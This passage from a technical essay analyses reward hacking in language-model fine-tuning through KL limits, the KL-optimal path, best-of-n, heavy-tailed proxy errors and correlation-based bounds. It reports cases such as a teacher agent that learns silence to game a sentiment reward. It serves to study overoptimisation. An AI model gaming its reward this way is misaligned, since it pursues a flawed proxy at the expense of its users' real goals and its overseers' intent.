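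For smooth networks, a different argument avoids the problem, though it is an inference from the definitions and not a published theorem. Suppose two rewards have no reversals on the network's policies but are not equivalent. Then two settings of the weights, θ and θ′, must tie under one reward and not under the other. Say both have a true reward of c, but θ has a proxy reward of a and θ′ has a larger proxy reward of b.

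1. Change the weights gradually from θ to θ′. The proxy reward passes through every value between a and b, so there are settings with a proxy reward strictly between the two.
2. Any such setting must have a true reward of exactly c. If it were lower, the setting would form a reversal with θ, and if it were higher, it would form one with θ′.
3. By continuity, these settings fill an open region of weight space, and the true reward is constant throughout that region.
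4. If the network is built from analytic functions (smooth functions, such as exponentials, that equal their own power series), J_true is an analytic function of the weights. Like the rational functions in the 2026 proof, it cannot be constant on an open region without being constant everywhere. The true reward is therefore trivial on the network's policies.

The argument also works with the two rewards swapped. So on the set of all policies such a network can represent, an unhackable pair is either equivalent or includes a trivial reward, just as on an open set. Inside a KL ball, the argument applies to every connected region of weight settings whose divergence is below the limit. The region containing the base policy includes every setting that gradual training can reach without exceeding the limit.

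The smoothness requirement matters because ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, allows exceptions. Suppose a network has one weight t and two yes-or-no prompts, and the true reward is 1 for the right answer to each. The proxy equals the true reward on the second prompt but gives both answers the same score on the first. Let the logit of the right answer be −ReLU(−t) on the first prompt and ReLU(t) on the second. As t rises to zero, the policy improves only on the first prompt, so the true reward rises and the proxy stays flat. As t rises above zero, the policy improves only on the second prompt, so both rewards rise. The pair is therefore unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent.

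This example would no longer work if a second weight adjusted the two answers separately. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and the argument covers those. It doesn't cover models that send each token to a few selected sub-networks, because their output can jump when the selection changes. Skalse and colleagues describe their characterisation of infinite sets as incomplete, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not complete it, so a full classification remains open.

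Equivalence on a network's policies is also weaker than equivalence on an open set. It does not imply that the proxy is a rescaled copy of the true reward, and it may not extend beyond the policies near the base policy. Agreement extends through the full set of policies because the gradients never vanish at full-support policies, but in a network a gradient can shrink to zero and reappear pointing the other way. Two rewards can therefore rank all the network's policies near the base policy identically and still conflict further out.

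### The KL-optimal path

This happens on a one-dimensional set that has a special place in fine-tuning. For a proxy reward s and a number λ of zero or more, let

π_λ(y) = π0(y) · exp( λ · s(y) ) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the base policy, and as λ grows, responses with high proxy scores take a larger share. These policies form the KL-optimal path. Substituting the formula into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for β = 1/λ and any policy π,

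J_proxy(π) − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · log Z(λ) − β · KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_λ and negative otherwise. So π_λ is the best policy for the penalised objective, and it has the highest proxy reward of all policies that are no farther from the base policy than it is.

To find how the true reward changes along the path, take the logarithm of π_λ(y) and differentiate with respect to λ. The derivative is s(y) − J_proxy(π_λ), so a response gains probability exactly when its score is above the current average. Multiplying by π_λ(y) gives the change in its probability, and weighting by the true reward r(y) and adding up gives

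dJ_true/dλ = Σ π_λ(y) · r(y) · ( s(y) − J_proxy(π_λ) ) = Cov(r, s),

where the covariance is over responses drawn from π_λ. Replacing r with s gives the rate for the proxy reward, which is the variance of s. This is positive unless every response has the same score, so the proxy reward always rises. No two policies on a stretch of the path form a reversal as long as the covariance is never negative there. With several prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt.

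The proxy (1, 1, 0) passes this test. With base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the covariance starts at 0.154. A and B have the same proxy score, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed along the path, and the average true reward of a response other than C stays at 0.9625. The true reward is therefore 0.9625 times the proxy reward, and both rise as the probability of C falls toward zero. The path contains no reversals for this pair of rewards, even though every KL ball around the base policy does.

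More generally, the path keeps responses with equal scores in the proportions that the base policy gave them, so their individual true rewards matter only through the average at each score. If that average never falls as the score rises, the covariance is never negative and the true reward never falls along the path. A proxy can then be wrong about many individual responses without causing a reversal.

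### A rare response that the proxy overrates

The covariance can be positive at the base policy and become negative later. Suppose the base policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 30%, 69% and 1%. A is good, B is useless and C is harmful, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The proxy scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 3.

| λ | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL in nats | Proxy reward | True reward |
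|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30%, 69%, 1% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 40.2%, 56.1%, 3.6% | 0.049 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 44.7%, 48.6%, 6.7% | 0.135 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 47.8%, 40.4%, 11.8% | 0.297 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 45.8%, 23.5%, 30.7% | 0.99 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 31.9%, 9.9%, 58.1% | 2.19 | 2.06 | −0.26 |

At first the true reward rises, because most of the new probability goes to A at the expense of B. But the weight of C grows as exp(3λ), while the weight of A grows only as exp(λ). At about 0.135 nats the covariance reaches zero, and from then on the harm from C outweighs the gain from A. By about 0.56 nats the true reward has fallen back to its starting value, and in the limit the model always gives C.

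The warning signs at the start are weak. A sample of 50 responses from the base policy has about a 60% chance of not including C, in which case the proxy matches the true reward on every response in the sample. The starting covariance of 0.174 is also larger than in the earlier example, where the path is safe.

If training could reach only policies on this path, a KL limit of 0.135 nats would make the pair unhackable, and the two rewards would even be equivalent on the allowed policies. A KL limit can therefore help on a thin set in a way that it cannot on an open one. The full ball of that radius still contains reversals off the path. For example, moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from A to C at the base policy raises the proxy reward from 0.33 to 0.332 and lowers the true reward from 0.29 to 0.288, at a divergence of about 0.00005 nats.

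### Best-of-n and similar paths

Developers usually cannot sample from the KL-optimal path exactly, because choosing even one token correctly would require adding up the weights of every possible continuation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this "computationally prohibitive". Practical methods such as best-of-n approximate the path. Best-of-n draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so increasing n produces a separate path of policies.

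Let u be a response's percentile among the base policy's proxy scores, from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, the percentile of the best of n responses has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is proportional to exp((n − 1) · log u). So best-of-n follows the KL-optimal path for a different proxy, log u, with λ = n − 1. If we treat n as continuous, the true reward changes at the rate Cov(r, log u).

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the KL-optimal policy with the same proxy reward.

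Their main theorem states that, for any bounded true reward, the true-reward curve along such a path either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. True reward would therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak would therefore not need to look for another.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Its proof uses a result that limits how often an average can change sign, but that result requires a fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with n. Suppose the true reward is 0 for responses below the 90th percentile of proxy score, 1 up to the 99.9th, 0 again up to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. Best-of-n then gives these values:

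| n | KL in nats | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.00 |

The curve rises, falls and rises again. This counterexample comes from checking the proof and is not a published correction. The paper's rule predicts the pattern from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest scores. The rule depends on the same theorem, so it is not reliable in general either.

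A narrower claim does hold for best-of-n and the KL-optimal path. If the average true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it, the true reward has at most one peak along either path. This is because, for any constant c, the average true reward minus c changes sign at most twice as the score rises, from negative to positive and back. The sign-change result, now applied to a fixed function, limits J_true − c to the same pattern along the path. The rare-response example meets the condition, since its true reward goes from 0 to 1 to −1 as the score rises.

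Khalaf and colleagues found single peaks in their experiments. In a synthetic test, they scored 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the highest-scoring ones. The true reward rose with n, then fell. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true reward. In some runs the true reward rose, then fell, while in others the proxy conflicted with it from the start and the base policy was the best choice.

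The proposed remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the point where the slope of the true-reward curve is zero. For soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n samples at random, favoring high scores, this is where the covariance is zero. The method needs a set of responses with known true rewards, at least for calibration. If the true-reward curve changes direction more than once, HedgeTune could stop at a lower peak or a trough.

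### Why training can leave the path

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, and nothing forces the resulting policies to follow the KL-optimal path. Even in the simplest setting, with one adjustable logit per response and no sampling noise, ordinary gradient ascent takes a different route. On the path, each logit rises in proportion to s(y). Gradient ascent on the proxy reward instead changes the logit of y in proportion to

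p(y) · ( s(y) − J_proxy ).

The factor p(y) gives common responses a larger push than rare ones with the same score. This can make the true reward fall as the proxy reward rises, even for the proxy (1, 1, 0), which is safe on the KL-optimal path. Suppose the base policy gives A 30% of the time, B 69.9% and C 0.1%. A and B have the same proxy score, but gradient ascent raises B's logit more than twice as fast as A's. One step changes the probabilities to about 29.17%, 70.74% and 0.09%. The proxy reward rises from 0.9990 to 0.9991, but the true reward falls from 0.9291 to 0.9284, at a divergence of about 0.0002 nats. On the KL-optimal path from the same base policy, A and B would keep their original ratio and the true reward would rise.

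Real training also departs from the KL-optimal path because it estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses. The high score of a rare response has no direct effect until that response is sampled. In the rare-response example, training could follow the early, beneficial part of the curve for longer than the path predicts, then turn quickly towards C. Shared weights cause another departure, because making one response more likely changes the probabilities of others, including responses to different prompts.

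If every response had its own logit, training with a KL penalty to full convergence would end at π_λ with λ = 1/β, whatever route it took. A network may be unable to represent that policy, because π_λ adds λ · s(y) to the log-probability of every complete response, up to a constant for each prompt. Having too few weights prevents the open-set theorem from applying directly to networks, and it can also keep even fully converged training off the KL-optimal path.

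## How much true reward can be lost inside a KL ball

Every KL ball around a full-support policy contains order reversals, but they are small when the ball is small. If the true reward of every response lies between 0 and 1, the radius alone limits how much true reward can be lost by switching between policies in the ball.

### A limit on the loss

The limit comes from a second way to measure the distance between policies. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in response probabilities:

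TV(π, π′) = ½ · Σ |π(y) − π′(y)|.

This is the amount of probability that has to move from some responses to others to turn one policy into the other. Moving a given amount of probability changes the true reward by at most that amount, because no two responses differ in true reward by more than 1. Pinsker's inequality states that TV(π, π0) is at most √(KL(π‖π0)/2). So for any policy π in a ball of radius ε,

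J_true(π0) − J_true(π) ≤ √(ε/2).

Every policy in the ball is within √(ε/2) of the base policy, so the true rewards of any two differ by at most twice that, or √(2ε). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same kind of bound for any bounded reward. That formula gives √(ε/2) if the reward is first shifted to run from −½ to ½.

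| Radius in nats | Limit on loss from the base policy | Limit on gap between two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

A reward between 0 and 1 can never fall by more than 1, so the first limit is uninformative at 2 nats. The limit on the gap between two policies is already uninformative at 0.5 nats. Ziegler and colleagues trained with KL targets of 6 to 10 nats, where both limits are uninformative.

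The limits are close to the best possible for small balls. Suppose half of the base policy's responses have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Within 0.1 nats, a policy can lower its share of good responses to 28%, which reduces its average true reward by 0.22. At 0.69 nats, it can produce only bad responses.

An exact formula is also available. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions, determines the reward gained by the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula for the KL-optimal path gives the gain directly as

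β · ( KL(π_λ‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_λ) ), with λ = 1/β.

The loss is largest when the proxy is the negative of the true reward. The policies on this proxy's KL-optimal path lose as much true reward as any policy at the same KL distance, and the formula gives the amount. In the example where half the responses are good, β is about 1.06 at 0.1 nats and the two divergences add up to 0.207, so the loss is again 0.22.

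Pinsker's bound therefore holds for every proxy, however bad, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular proxy is good. It also limits gains as strictly as losses. Within a radius of 0.0002 nats, fine-tuning can change true reward by at most 0.01 in either direction. Mroueh is mainly interested in gains, and points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed this limit.

The radius must cover the whole response. A limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which makes the limit on the loss 0.71. With many prompts, a limit on the average divergence gives the same limit on the average loss, because the square root is concave, but the loss on a single prompt can exceed that limit. With 1,000 equally common prompts and an average of 0.01 nats, a policy can diverge by 10 nats on one prompt and answer it as badly as possible.

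### Reversals above a tolerance

A weaker definition of safety ignores reversals too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues propose approximate unhackability, which counts a reversal only if the two policies differ in true reward by more than a chosen tolerance. They leave its study to future work. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a similar relaxation for world models, on the grounds that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety. It counts a reversal only if the difference between the two policies exceeds the tolerance both in the real environment and in the model.

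Requiring a large difference on both sides makes sense for world models, since the same reward function scores the policies in each. It would work badly for proxy rewards because their scale is arbitrary. Dividing every proxy score by 1,000 would shrink all the proxy differences below the tolerance without changing how the proxy ranks the policies. The version Skalse and colleagues suggest avoids this problem because it measures only the true reward.

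By Pinsker's inequality, every pair of rewards is approximately unhackable on a ball of radius ε, with a tolerance of √(2ε). The bound gives a tolerance of 0.1 at a radius of 0.005 nats, and a tolerance of 0.01 at 0.00005 nats.

A designer who knows something about the proxy's errors can allow a larger ball. Let e(y) = s(y) − r(y) be the amount by which the proxy reward for response y exceeds the true reward. If a change to the policy raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward, the average of e must rise by more than the true reward falls. The loss in true reward is therefore smaller than the range of e (its largest value minus its smallest).

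In the three-response example, the proxy reward is 0.1 too high for B and correct for A and C. No reversal can reduce true reward by as much as 0.1, even without a KL limit, so the pair is approximately unhackable on the set of all policies at that tolerance. Inside a KL ball, the limits from the proxy's error and the KL radius combine, because the average error can rise above its value at the base policy by at most the error's range times √(ε/2). The earlier reversal, at 0.0011 nats, reduced true reward by 0.0011. At that distance, the combined limit on the loss is 0.0023, compared with 0.023 from Pinsker's inequality alone.

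This argument follows directly from the definitions. Mroueh similarly uses the largest error to bound how much the true reward can improve under best-of-n. The range is hard to use in practice because it covers every possible response, including gibberish that nobody has scored by hand. Even a very rare response makes the range large if the proxy badly overrates it. One way to give such responses less weight is to use the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the base policy.

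For world models, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a limit that depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most δ in total variation. No reversal exceeds the tolerance if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is less than √(tolerance/δ). At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, so this guarantee requires a tolerance of about 100δ or more. Reward errors accumulate more slowly. If a proxy's error has range η at each step, no reversal at this horizon can lose more than 10η.

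A KL penalty gives a similar guarantee to a fixed radius. If the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and a policy beats the base policy on the penalised score, then its gain in proxy reward exceeds β times its KL divergence from the base policy. Pinsker's inequality limits that gain to √(KL/2), so the divergence must be below 1/(2β²). The same inequality then limits the loss of true reward to less than 1/(2β). With β = 5, such a policy loses less than 0.1. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

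### The KL price of a rare outcome

Pinsker's inequality treats all changes in probability alike, but KL charges more for making rare behaviour common. Suppose an outcome, which could be one response or a whole class of them, has probability q under the base policy and p under the new one. The divergence is at least

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The new policy has exactly this KL divergence if it changes only the total probability of the outcome and keeps the relative probabilities inside and outside the outcome the same.

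| Probability under the base policy | Price of raising it to 1% | To 50% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.08 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| one in a billion | 0.15 nats | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |
| 10^−100 | 2.2 nats | 114 nats | 230 nats |

At 2 nats, Pinsker's bound is vacuous, but a policy can still raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most about 18%. A KL limit is therefore a strong barrier to doing something strange most of the time but a weak one to doing it occasionally, because the logarithm of the outcome's rarity is multiplied by the probability that the new policy produces it. Making an outcome a thousand times rarer under the pretrained policy adds 6.9 nats to the KL needed to produce it always, but only 0.07 nats to the KL needed to produce it 1% of the time.

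The formula also gives a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality when the base policy is already good. It still holds if J_true(π) and J_true(π0) replace p and q. Suppose we mark each response as a pass with probability equal to its true reward. This step cannot increase the divergence, and J_true is the overall probability of a pass. If the base policy has an average true reward of 0.99, no policy within 2 nats of it can have an average true reward below about 0.42.

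If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an outcome that happens 1% of the time can lower the expected reward by at most 0.01. This is reassuring only if the worst outcome is not much worse than an ordinary bad answer. Suppose instead that a good answer is worth 1, a useless one 0 and a disaster −1,000. If the base policy causes the disaster once in a billion responses, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy can cause it once in a hundred, an expected loss of about 10. Rescaling these rewards to fit between 0 and 1 would make the bound apply again, but the difference between a good answer and a useless one would then be only about 0.001.

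A trainer may also fail to notice the KL divergence, because the 0.15 nats come almost entirely from the one response in a hundred whose log-ratio is about 16, and a batch of 64 responses has a better than even chance of containing no such response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) addresses the gap between the KL penalty in theory and in practice, where trainers estimate it from samples and clip it. The paper divides the resulting error into sampling error, clipping error, and reward-shift error, which covers both the reward model's mistakes and the policy's movement away from the data used to train the reward model. Clipping can cut off the large log-ratios that give rare behaviour a high KL penalty.

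### Heavy-tailed errors

Occasional behaviour adds little KL divergence, which becomes a serious problem when a few responses have enormous proxy scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often very large values occur under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

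"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof raises the total probability of all scores above a threshold t from its base value p to c/t, for any constant c. These scores then contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is about c/t times log(1/p). For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t rises.

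With c = 10, the calculation for a power-law tail and an exponential tail is as follows.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Price if the original probability was t⁻³ | Price if it was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Another theorem extends the result to policies in processes where each action has a deterministic effect and the reward depends only on the final state. A language model writing a response meets both conditions. Neither result requires the error to be independent of the true reward.

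Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average returns to the base policy's value as the divergence shrinks to zero. The policy then achieves a huge proxy reward with almost no improvement in true reward. They think a similar failure is likely with a fixed KL limit. Once rare, extreme scores dominate the average proxy reward, a policy can raise that average further by making those scores more extreme, without necessarily using more KL. Improving its ordinary responses would add little to the proxy reward.

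Their positive theorem assumes that the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and that the true reward has no upper limit. The expected true reward of the best policy under the penalty then grows without bound as β falls to zero. (For this, the tails must be thinner than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution are. With an exponential tail, the penalised score can be infinite for small β, and no best policy exists.)

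If the error is independent of the true reward under the base policy, it remains independent all along the KL-optimal path. The covariance of the true reward with the proxy then equals the variance of the true reward, which is never negative. By the covariance rule, the true reward therefore never falls along the path, even when the errors are very large.

Strictly speaking, the heavy-tail theorems do not apply to the finite processes covered by Skalse and colleagues' theorems, because a finite set of responses has a highest score and a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. With a bounded proxy, the gain at a fixed small radius can be large but is always bounded.

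A finite example shows the same waste. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and, independently of this, the proxy reward is 1,000 too high for one response in a billion. At a divergence of 0.15 nats, the KL-optimal policy produces these overrated responses 1% of the time, which adds 10 to the expected proxy reward. Nearly all of the divergence comes from making them more likely, so the expected true reward rises only from 0.5 to 0.504. Without the error, the same divergence would have raised it to 0.77.

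To test whether real reward models behave like this, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text from a chat model looked roughly normal, and scores for random tokens were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no evidence of a heavy tail. The best sequence scored about 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that output this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavier tail.

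Light tails alone do not explain why real training overoptimises. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which cannot happen on the KL-optimal path if the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the two are dependent. They also show that an unbiased error is not enough. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre responses. Selecting only responses above an ever higher proxy score leaves the average true reward bounded instead of letting it grow. (The paper gives a limit of 0, though the limit works out at 1, the top of the range.)

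Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to this problem by replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which charges more for large probability ratios. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(π‖π0) = log( Σ π(y)^α · π0(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

Raising an outcome's probability from one in a billion to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 11.5 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), for any positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but not power laws. Their bound contains a constant that doesn't vanish as the radius shrinks, so it rules out unlimited gains but doesn't show that a small ball allows only small gains. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed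 rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher-order Rényi limits kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL limits did. A Rényi ball around a full-support policy still contains an open set, so limiting Rényi divergence doesn't eliminate reversals.

Best-of-n sampling limits the risk from rare bad outcomes because it can make no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-billion outcome becomes at most a one-in-a-million outcome. The KL divergence from the base policy is then at most about 5.9 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats could produce the same outcome 31% of the time, so policies with the same KL divergence can carry very different risks.

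### When the base policy is itself a predictor

All of these limits compare the new policy with the base policy, so they are only as reassuring as the base policy is. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write, and it gives some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable optimiser can exploit this.

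KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a base policy trained to predict that person takes it 0.5% of the time. The divergence of the person from the base policy is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the base policy has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person. Training the base policy keeps the person's divergence from it small, but does not limit the new policy's divergence from the person.

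For an average reward between 0 and 1, the gap matters less because total variation, unlike KL, obeys the triangle inequality. If the new policy is within 0.1 nats of the base policy and the person is within 0.005, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss of true reward relative to the person to 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers situations where the base policy gives little information about what the person would do.

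In the theorem, the base policy is an ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted person's behaviour. Write a second program that gives the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then switches to pursuing high reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. This number is small if the event, the reward and the other quantities needed for the search are simple to describe.
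3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours one over the other. The second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. Once the event happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of at least about 2^−Δ. A new policy can follow it from then on at a total price of at most about 0.69·Δ nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, the KL divergence would be about 14 nats, whether the behaviour lasted for ten steps or ten million. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem does not establish how bad the reward-seeking policy is. That depends on a separate premise, that nearly maximal reward under an imperfect objective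 tends to require harmful behaviour.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, was both the base policy and the student. The proxy reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The agent's design capped the total KL at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

With a total KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The agent used much of its KL limit on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently. When episodes were longer but the total limit was the same, the agent was silent about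 as often at 10 nats and more often at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the base model a better teacher than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

A limit of 10 nats is far beyond the range where Pinsker's inequality gives any protection, so a large change in behaviour is not surprising in itself. Cohen and colleagues make the more specific claim that the agent moved further from human conversation than from the base model. They infer this, without measuring it, because e^10 is about 22,000 and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this. The experiment does not test the claim that high-reward policies are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

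Other measures of distance are not necessarily safer than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, the policy that maximizes the proxy raises the probability only of proxy-optimal actions, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. Even a small limit can therefore allow an action that the base policy never takes, whereas any finite KL limit forbids it. Bounds based on Pinsker's inequality use total variation, so they do not capture this advantage of KL.

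They propose replacing the base policy with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every explanation of the trusted person's behavior that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability, the person's true policy is among these explanations, so the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. If the person would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy in the ball can take it.

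The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. It asks less often as it learns, but it may always need someone available. Computing the imitator exactly is infeasible. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained together might approximate it. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models could all miss the same plausible explanation.

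## Guarantees weaker than unhackability that depend on the base policy

The 2022 definition counts every order reversal, including reversals that no optimiser would ever encounter. A developer might reasonably want to know only that the trained policy is better than the one it started from. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the conservativeness of their definitions weakens their conclusion, and they leave open whether a hackable proxy could be safe in a probabilistic or approximate sense, or under limited optimisation.

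They began with the strict version because reinforcement learning is hard to predict, and a better algorithm can suddenly change behaviour. In HalfCheetah, a widely studied simulated running task, one new method found a cartwheeling motion that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A guarantee that covered only expected policies would not have applied to the cartwheel.

This reason matters less inside a small KL ball, because the ball limits how large a surprise can be. A guarantee that compares each policy only with the base policy may then be enough.

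### Hacking as doing worse than the base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use this comparison to define reward hacking. They require a reasonable proxy, which has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes the negative of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of some policy that is optimal for it.

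Their traffic simulation shows why they chose this form. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, which is the behaviour the designer had in mind, but an optimised self-driving car breaks the correlation by stopping on the on-ramp. It blocks the cars behind it, so highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars. Average speed rises while the blocked drivers wait indefinitely.

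A reward model can also meet the requirement. If its mean squared error on samples from the base policy is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8.

Under the new definition, the proxy in the three-response example no longer counts as hackable, even though every KL ball around the base policy contains reversals. With base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the proxy (1, 1, 0) has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward (1, 0.9, 0). The policies that maximize the proxy produce only responses A and B, so they earn at least 0.9 in true reward, compared with 0.77 for the base policy.

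Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on how good the base policy is. If the base policy gave A 95% of the time, B 4% and C 1%, it would earn 0.986. "Always B" would then count as hacking, even though the proxy and true reward are unchanged.

### A bound on the change in true reward

The correlation also gives a guarantee for policies that are not optimal for the proxy. For a single prompt, the derivation needs only the base policy's averages and standard deviations. Let z(y) be the true reward of response y, standardised by subtracting its average under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation, σ_true. Let w(y) be the proxy reward, standardised in the same way with σ_proxy. Then split the proxy into two parts:

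w(y) = ρ · z(y) + h(y).

Under the base policy, h has mean zero, variance 1 − ρ² and no correlation with z. It is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain.

A new policy π changes the average of h from zero to Σ (π(y) − π0(y)) · h(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by √π0(y) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this change is at most

√(1 − ρ²) · √χ²(π‖π0), where χ²(π‖π0) = Σ (π(y) − π0(y))² / π0(y).

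The second expression is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Whatever part of the proxy's rise does not come from h must come from the true reward, so

ΔJ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · ( ΔJ_proxy / σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ),

where Δ means the change from the base policy. This agrees with the main theorem of *Correlated Proxies*, which uses normalised visit counts in place of response probabilities and so covers any decision process. The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does, and full support ensures this.

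The right-hand side is positive whenever the new policy scores higher than the base policy on

J_proxy(π) − σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²(π‖π0).

Any policy that raises this penalised score has a higher true reward than the base policy. The required penalty strength falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

### The rare response again

In the earlier example of a rare response that the proxy overrates, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of about 0.69 under the base policy. The bound gives these values for policies on the KL-optimal path:

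| KL in nats | χ² | Lowest possible change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 0.13 | +0.057 | +0.076 |
| 0.135 | 0.46 | +0.077 | +0.090 |
| 0.297 | 1.38 | +0.066 | +0.070 |
| 0.99 | 9.19 | −0.146 | −0.139 |
| 2.19 | 33.1 | −0.611 | −0.552 |

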